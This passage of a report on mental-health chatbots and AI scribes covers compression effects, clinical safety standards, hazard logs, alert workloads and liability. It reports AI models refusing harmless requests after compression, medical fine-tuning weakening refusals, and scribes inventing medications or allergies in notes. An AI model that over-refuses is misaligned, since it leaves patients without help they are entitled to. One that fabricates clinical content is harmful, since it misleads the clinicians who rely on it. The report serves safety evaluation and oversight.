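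At 4 bits, one model produced harmful content more often and the other less often. The second model also seemed to refuse more harmless requests, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The 8-bit versions showed no significant shift once Kaya corrected for the number of tests. Neither the number of bits nor a general measure of quality predicted the changes. Kaya used prompts written to provoke harmful replies, so the size of the shifts doesn't carry over to ordinary patients.

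Measurement problems can hide small changes caused by compression or make changes appear where there are none. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), two people who labelled 100 items reached only fair agreement, with a kappa of 0.38. Some of the tiny models in that study refused few harmful requests even before compression, so their refusal rates could not fall much further. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that compression did not make a model less safe, even if the model was unsafe from the start.

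Bandara and colleagues' zero-egress app stores two of its models, Gemma and Qwen2, in different 4-bit formats, so a buyer can infer little about one from a good result for the other. A model that refuses harmful requests may still fail to detect that a user is in danger. No published study appears to compare a current model with its own 4-bit version in long conversations with suicidal users.

### Can clinical training make up for size?

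Training a model for one narrow task can help. Byun and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models on about 4,000 Reddit posts, which three hosted models had labelled by majority vote. The fine-tuning improved crisis detection by up to 5.7 percentage points. The models had at least 14 billion parameters, so they would suit a clinic's server better than a phone.

Broader medical training is a less reliable way to improve safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from and found no significant overall gain in safety. One model family improved and three got worse. The paper attributes this to training on clinical questions, which rewards a model for answering and can weaken its earlier training to refuse.

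*TrustMH-Bench* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that six specialised models did well in conversation but were worse than six general-purpose models at identifying crises, judging their severity and escalating. Size could explain much of this gap, because the general-purpose group included GPT-5.1 and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Among the specialised models, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meditron3 did far better than the 8-billion-parameter version.

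*Reasoning Over Recall* (2026) compared two therapy models with 7 billion parameters with two general-purpose models about half that size. All four could look up the same clinical sources. The smaller, general-purpose models gave more empathetic responses and handled context better, and all four did well on safety. Four models are too few to settle the question, but a clinic shouldn't pay extra for a model just because it was trained on therapy conversations.

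### What a buyer should test

A clinic should test the exact version that patients will use, with the same compressed file, software and instructions on the same kind of device. A vendor that quotes a score for Qwen3-8B may have tested the uncompressed model on a server. The clinic should also ask which method and format the vendor used to compress the model.

The test cases should include people who only hint at suicide, people who turn down help, and harmless messages to check whether the model raises too many alarms. Exam results and writing quality can't replace these cases, since both can stay the same while the model becomes less safe.

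The most informative comparison is to run the original and compressed versions on the same cases and count those where only one version fails. Suppose that, in 200 conversations, only the compressed version fails in 14 and only the original fails in 4. If compression made no real difference, each version would be equally likely to be the one that failed, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The clinic would therefore have good reason to reject the compressed version. A split of 9 to 9 would be no evidence that compression had made the model worse.

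The clinic should also set a minimum standard and include a leading hosted model for comparison, since the original model may itself have been poor. Clinicians should read every conversation in which the local model missed a danger.

The clinic should repeat the test after every change to the model, the compression, the instructions or the software that runs it. A test such as VERA-MH is inexpensive enough to repeat this often. A small clinic could make the vendor's results on the installed version a condition of purchase.

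If there is enough memory, 8 bits is the safer choice for a given model, but the same memory could hold a larger model at 4 bits. Qwen3-8B needs about 8 GB at 8 bits, while Qwen3-14B needs about 7 GB at 4 bits. In Byun and colleagues' test, the larger model labelled 72% of posts exactly right and the smaller one 66%, but a bad 4-bit version could lose that advantage. None of these studies compared a larger 4-bit model with a smaller 8-bit one on crisis conversations, so a clinic choosing between them would have to run both on its own test cases.

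## Clinical governance and whether human oversight works

A model that passes a clinic's own tests will still fail some patients, so the clinic needs people and procedures to catch those failures. England has unusually detailed requirements for this in two safety standards for health software.

### What the English standards require

DCB0129 covers companies that make health software, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use it. Both apply whether or not the software is a medical device. Each company and organisation must keep a hazard log, a list of the ways the software could harm patients, and write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the software is acceptably safe for a stated use. A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, oversees the work.

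A manufacturer can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but each organisation must assess its own use of the product (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*). The same chatbot is more dangerous in a service that has no crisis team after 5 pm.

NHS England's *Clinical risk management standards* describes compliance as mandatory, but the legal duty is weaker. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. This means they must take the standards into account and need a good reason to depart from them. Newer laws allow for a duty to comply, including for IT suppliers, and NHS England expects to use those powers in future revisions of the standards.

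NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards* reports that a consultation on revising the standards ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. Focus groups held beforehand identified AI governance as a gap. A health service could therefore follow the 2018 standards and still have no plan for a model that changes after launch.

American guidance puts more of this work on the maker. FDA staff told the agency's advisers that makers of therapy devices should apply ISO 14971, an international standard for managing risk, and gave missed crises as an example of a hazard. The US appears to have no national equivalent of DCB0160 that clinics must follow. Grando and Solomonides list enforceable safety standards and monitoring after launch among their priorities for US policy.

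### From the first decision to withdrawal

Suppose an NHS trust, a public body that runs health services, wants to give patients a chatbot to use between therapy sessions. It first has to decide which patients the chatbot is for. It might choose adults with mild or moderate depression who already have a therapist, and exclude anyone with psychosis, mania or a recent suicide attempt. Staff would need to recheck each patient's eligibility during treatment, because someone who qualified at the start may later become suicidal.

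The trust also needs a named clinician with the authority to switch the chatbot off. Calling the project a pilot doesn't remove these duties. For AI scribes, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* limits pilots to four months and warns trusts against using pilots to bypass compliance.

Before patients agree to use a chatbot, they should know whether anyone reads their messages, during what hours, and when staff would break confidentiality. In a case invented by Grando and Solomonides, nobody told the user, Nico, that his chatbot couldn't manage a crisis.

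Grando and Solomonides also describe an escalation protocol that runs from automated check-ins to outreach by health workers or emergency clinicians. The trust would have to add names and response times. For instance, a therapist might phone the same day if a patient wishes to be dead but has no plan, and the crisis team within 15 minutes if the patient has one. If the patient doesn't answer, someone needs the patient's current address and the authority to send emergency services there. A test alert at two in the morning would show whether the arrangement works.

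Staff need training in what the chatbot misses, and a way to report incidents. In England, local reports feed into a national patient-safety database, and staff can report problems with medical devices to the regulator through its Yellow Card scheme.

Proper incident monitoring is expensive. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume, Alison Darcy describes Woebot's safety committee, chaired by an outside physician, and a separate head of device vigilance with supporting staff. They had 24 hours to report a serious event after learning of it. Darcy warns that when such governance costs too much, companies may be tempted to act as if they were unregulated.

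Woebot engaged with more than 1.5 million people, and the company detected no serious adverse events, but this is limited evidence of safety. In clinical research, serious adverse events normally include any death or hospital admission during a study, whatever the cause, and there must have been many among so many people. Woebot's staff relied on users' reports, surveys and reviews of flagged conversations, so they would usually not have learned what happened to someone who stopped writing.

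Someone must also decide when a new version can reach patients. At ELFT, an NHS trust in east London, the *Clinical IT Safety Policy* (2022) requires a change-control board, whose members must include the safety officer, to review deployments, the safety case and the hazard log. For scribes, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) tells trusts to secure contract rights to audit suppliers and manage changes, including when a supplier updates its AI model.

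DCB0160 also covers the risks of switching a system off. Users of Earkick and Youper had no such protection when both disappeared from app stores without notice. A trust could require 90 days' notice from its supplier, contact every active patient and move any transcripts it needs into the medical record.

### A hazard-log entry for a missed suicide risk

The entry below is for the trust's hypothetical chatbot. Its scores come from a risk matrix in the NHS's *Core Information Standard* that combines five levels of harm with five levels of likelihood.

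| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The chatbot does not flag suicidal intent, and nobody contacts the patient |
| Possible causes | Indirect wording; a new model version; an alert sent to an inbox that nobody watches |
| Harm | One patient dies ("major") |
| Likelihood and score before controls | High; 4 out of 5, unacceptable |
| Controls | Exclusion of high-risk patients; tests with indirect wording before each update; a help button on every screen; two people on call for alerts |
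| Likelihood and score after controls | Low; 3 out of 5, undesirable |
| Owner | Head of the crisis team |
| Evidence | Test results; time from each alert to the phone call |
| Next review | After any missed case, model update or change in night staffing |

A score of 3 is acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical, so the trust would have to explain why it can't do more. The matrix is also coarse. A single death scores 3 at both medium and low likelihood, so a control that reduced the likelihood from medium to low wouldn't change the score.

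The risk score depends heavily on whether the trust rates the risk to one patient or across the whole service. A death after a missed warning is very unlikely for any one patient but much more likely across thousands of patients over several years, and there could be more than one. Multiple deaths count as "catastrophic", which scores an unacceptable 4 even at low likelihood. The trust should rate the risk across the whole service because it is deciding whether to run that service. It should also compare that risk with the risk in current care, since therapists working without a chatbot also miss suicidal patients.

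Teams also fill in the log differently. Safehand, a consultancy that runs courses on the standards, says in its *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* that the template's columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" confuse many people. If one team's initial score accounts for the chatbot's built-in crisis detector and another's doesn't, the two scores can't be compared. The initial score in the entry above doesn't account for any controls.

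### Few services have the safety documents

In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations about their digital tools. Of the tools with data, 17.3% had both safety cases and 70.1% had no documented assurance. Only 13 of the 204 organisations that replied had both safety cases for every tool they used.

These figures cover all kinds of health software, and a tool without a safety case isn't necessarily dangerous. But no central body monitors compliance, so a patient can't assume that someone has checked the chatbot their clinic recommends.

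Staffing explains part of the problem. Trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers on average, according to a follow-up analysis described in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*. The average trust in the original survey had 107 tools, or roughly 80 for each full-time officer. That allows less than three working days a year per tool, and most officers have other duties.

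The researchers want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English health services, to enforce the standards. They also propose combining central assessment with local risk management. That seems sensible for AI, because dozens of trusts shouldn't each have to examine the same model, but some risks depend on details only the trust knows, such as who answers its phones at night.

### AI scribes and the clinician's signature

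AI scribes should be one of the easier tools to oversee, because the clinician was in the room and can compare the draft with what happened. But errors are common enough to make checking the drafts demanding.

*Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites research on AI-written notes in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 sentences. About 1.5% contained invented material, and the omission rate was 3.5%. If errors were spread at random, the chance of at least one invention in a 40-sentence note would be:

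1 − 0.985⁴⁰ = 45%

Errors probably cluster in difficult conversations, so the true share of affected notes may be lower. But checking an occasional note wouldn't be enough.

Other studies found frequent errors. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of staff surveyed during an outpatient trial reported invented content, including medications and drug allergies nobody had discussed. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions in all six products it tested. RT Magazine's *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes* reports that the US Veterans Health Administration compared 11 AI scribes with 18 clinicians on recordings of standardised visits, and the clinicians wrote better notes.

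Small errors can matter a great deal in psychiatry. In the study of psychiatric consultations, a scribe wrongly recorded a patient's emotional state as "euphoric", which could lead a later reader to suspect mania. *Beyond human ears* points out that scribes that only process sound also miss visible distress. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* found errors of clinical interpretation and attribution in notes that an AI model had rewritten in everyday language for patients.

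In *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England tells clinicians to check every note soon enough for the review to be meaningful. A therapist with six sessions in a row may not look at the first note until evening. By then, an invented allergy may still stand out, but a missing remark about suicide is much harder to notice because nothing on the page points to it. Checking also takes some of the time the scribe was meant to save. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, said that the saved time "has now been replaced with the time that's required to review", TechTarget reports.

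Clinicians' own reports are a weak measure of how well this review works. In a pilot at a mental-health trust in northern England, described by NHS Providers, 61% to 80% of participants said the scribe's output was correct without editing. But a clinician who overlooks an error will also call the note correct. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* has the same weakness, since clinicians audited their own notes. A better check would be for a second person to compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings, although many services delete recordings once the clinician has approved the note.

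More detailed notes don't necessarily lead to more care. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared notes from primary-care visits at two large American health systems. According to *AI Hears More but Does Less in Primary Care*, a report on the study, notes made with AI scribes described psychiatric symptoms in more detail, but those visits were less likely to lead to action. The researchers didn't assign scribes at random, so doctors who used them may have differed from those who didn't. Scribes may also record passing complaints that a doctor would have reasonably left out.

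In England, a clinician doesn't need explicit consent to use a scribe for a patient's care, but must tell the patient at the start of the session and respect a refusal. Illinois requires written consent for recorded sessions. In the northern English pilot, 89% to 96% of patients agreed to the scribe. NHS Providers also reports that consent at another trust depended partly on how confidently the clinician explained the technology, so a high rate doesn't prove that patients understood it. NHS England suggests that clinicians may decide against using a scribe in highly sensitive conversations, which could include many therapy sessions.

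Local checks now matter more for some AI scribes. On 29 July 2026, Britain's device regulator confirmed that some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. A scribe that supports diagnosis or treatment is still a device, so a trust has to notice when an update adds either function.

### The arithmetic of alerts

Reviewing a chatbot's crisis alerts is harder because the reviewer wasn't part of the conversation and most alerts may be false. Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot in a week and 150 of them are at risk of suicide, in line with OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and doesn't flag 99% of the others (its specificity).

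- People at risk whom it flags: 150 × 0.90 = 135
- People at risk whom it misses: 150 − 135 = 15
- False alarms: 99,850 × 0.01 = about 1,000

Of roughly 1,135 alerts, 135 are real, or about one in eight. Reviewing all of them at ten minutes each would take about 190 hours a week. One person on duty day and night would fall behind, because a week has 168 hours. Keeping two people on duty at all times would take about ten full-time staff. At the same rates, ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 would require about 1.5 million hours of review a week.

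Small changes in the detector make a large difference to the work:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | At-risk people missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 15 | 4,990 | 3% | 850 |
| 90% | 99% | 15 | 1,000 | 12% | 190 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 15 | 100 | 57% | 39 |
| 70% | 99.9% | 45 | 100 | 51% | 34 |

A company can usually reduce false alarms by making its detector less sensitive, as in the last row. This makes the reviewers' workload manageable, but 30 more people at risk get no help. Buyers should therefore ask for the numbers of false alarms and missed cases at the same setting.

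They should also ask whether specificity is measured per user or per message. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, someone who sends 50 such messages has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

The same detector's alarms are much more likely to be correct in a clinic where more patients are at risk. If 100 of a clinic's 2,000 patients were suicidal, it would find 90 of them and raise 19 false alarms. Living Well Consortium, a group of talking-therapy providers in Birmingham, flagged 12% of incoming patients for risk after it introduced an AI assessment tool, according to an NHS Providers guide. If that rate applied to all of its roughly 11,000 referrals a year, staff would have to assess about 25 flagged patients a week. The guide, which NHS Providers produced with the company behind Limbic Access, doesn't report how many flags were correct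 or how many at-risk patients the tool missed.

### Can reviewers catch the failures?

People who see many false alarms tend to stop taking alarms seriously. Doctors, for example, override most warnings from hospital prescribing software, often because the warning doesn't matter for that patient. A reviewer who dismisses seven false crisis alerts for each real one could easily develop the same habit. Reviewers may be more careful with crisis alerts because these are more serious than most prescribing warnings, but crisis alerts are also harder to judge from a few lines of text.

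A second AI model could screen the alerts first. If it removed 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones, review would fall from 190 hours to about 37, but 13 or 14 more people at risk would get no response. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume, the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman warns against AI interventions evaluating themselves without human experts. A clinic that adds such a filter should at least have clinicians read a sample of the alerts it discards.

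The detector also misses 15 people. A therapist who knows that software is screening messages may read fewer of them and take the absence of an alert as a good sign. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. NHS England lists it among the risks of AI scribes, and it could matter more when nobody sees the original conversation.

Reviewers who read the chats of 1,000 random users would probably find none of these misses, since the example has only one missed person for every 6,600 or so users without an alert. It would be more useful to feed invented suicidal conversations into the system each week, without telling the reviewers, and measure how many end in a phone call. This would test the detector, the message to staff and the person on duty together.

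Some evidence suggests that alerts help when staff are close to the patient. NHS Providers describes an evaluation of camera-based monitoring on 29 mental-health wards, where the software warned staff when, for example, a patient spent a long time in a higher-risk area. Incidents such as self-harm, falls and assaults dropped by 21% to 29% after the wards adopted it, though results varied between wards and other changes may have contributed. A ward nurse can reach the patient in seconds, but someone reviewing chatbot alerts may know only a username.

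### Monitoring against confidentiality

An app that sends no data off the phone can't alert a clinician, and its developer can't tell whether it has started to give worse advice. Better engineering can't remove this conflict between privacy and oversight, because an alert is data leaving the phone. Developers can only limit what the app sends and let the user decide when it sends it.

One compromise is to run the crisis detector on the phone and ask the user before sending anything. The app might show a message with only a name, a phone number and a request for a call. The user could then approve or cancel the message. No company would hold the conversation, and users could dismiss most false alarms themselves, which would save staff a lot of time.

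However, many people in danger would also press cancel. Suppose half of the flagged people who are at risk approve the alert, and 5% of those flagged by mistake do. With the detector in the first example, staff would get about 118 alerts, which would take 20 hours to review. But only about 68 of the 150 people at risk would get a call, compared with 135 if every alert went straight to staff.

A detector small enough for a phone would probably find fewer people. In Byun and colleagues' test on Reddit posts, an 8-billion-parameter model found about half of the crises. At that rate, with half of users approving, about 38 of the 150 people at risk would get a call. The private design would still reach more people than full monitoring if full monitoring drove away more than about 70% of those at risk. That could happen with soldiers who fear that exposure would hurt their careers, but it seems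 unlikely with patients who already talk openly to a therapist.

Users could instead give permission in advance, while they are well, and have a few minutes to cancel each alert. This would help someone who is too distressed to press a button. OpenAI's Trusted Contact also asks users to choose someone in advance, but OpenAI staff read the conversation before they alert anyone. Without that review, false alarms would go straight to a friend or therapist. Users need a private way to change the contact, in case they come to fear the person they chose.

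A clinic should offer alerts only at hours when someone will answer them. A patient who believes that a therapist has been told may wait for a call that isn't coming. If there is no night cover, it is safer to tell users repeatedly, as Woebot did, that nobody is reading their messages in real time.

A clinic could check for some drift without reading private conversations by running simulated ones on a spare phone with the version its patients use. This would detect changes in the model but not in the patients, such as an influx of teenagers who describe distress in new slang. Phones could also send weekly counts of alerts, with random noise added to protect each user, but the counts wouldn't show whether the alerts were right. Some patients might agree to share transcripts, though those with the most to hide would probably refuse.

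### Who is liable when oversight fails

English law on liability for AI tools is largely untested, and NHS England advises trusts to consult lawyers before buying an AI scribe. It warns that a trust may have to pay for a failure if nobody can establish who else was liable, or if the supplier lacks enough insurance. This is because the trust has a "non-delegable" duty of care, which means it cannot pass responsibility for its patients to a contractor. The trust can still sue the supplier afterwards.

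Individual clinicians can also be liable. According to SSLMCs, which represents family doctors, a June 2025 NHS England notice placed liability for using a non-compliant scribe on the organisation or the clinician. Patients can often sue a doctor's employer and may have a claim against the maker of a defective product. The American Bazaar's opinion article *The ambient AI scribe illusion* (2026) therefore overstates the law when it argues that only the physician who signs a note is liable for it, not the health system or the software company.

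There is a good argument for holding clinicians responsible for the notes they sign, since they can correct them before anyone relies on them. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot conversation that happens while the therapist is asleep and unable to intervene. If a clinic gives one person 1,100 alerts a week to review and that person misses a real one, blaming them draws attention away from the staffing decision that made the mistake likely.

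Developers are best placed to take responsibility for the model itself, because they can see failures across many clinics and correct them for everyone. Having to pay damages would give them a reason to do so. But the care provider controls whether the chatbot is given to someone who should have been excluded and whether anyone monitors the alert inbox. Making the provider pay for all harm, however, would leave small clinics insuring against model faults they can't detect.

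Patients fare worst when each party blames another and nobody pays compensation. The English approach avoids much of this by letting an injured patient claim against the trust, which can then recover money from the supplier. It works less well for a small private clinic, which could go bankrupt before it recovers anything. Such a clinic should check before signing that the supplier's insurance covers a patient's death, and that the contract gives it access to the logs it would need to prove what went wrong.
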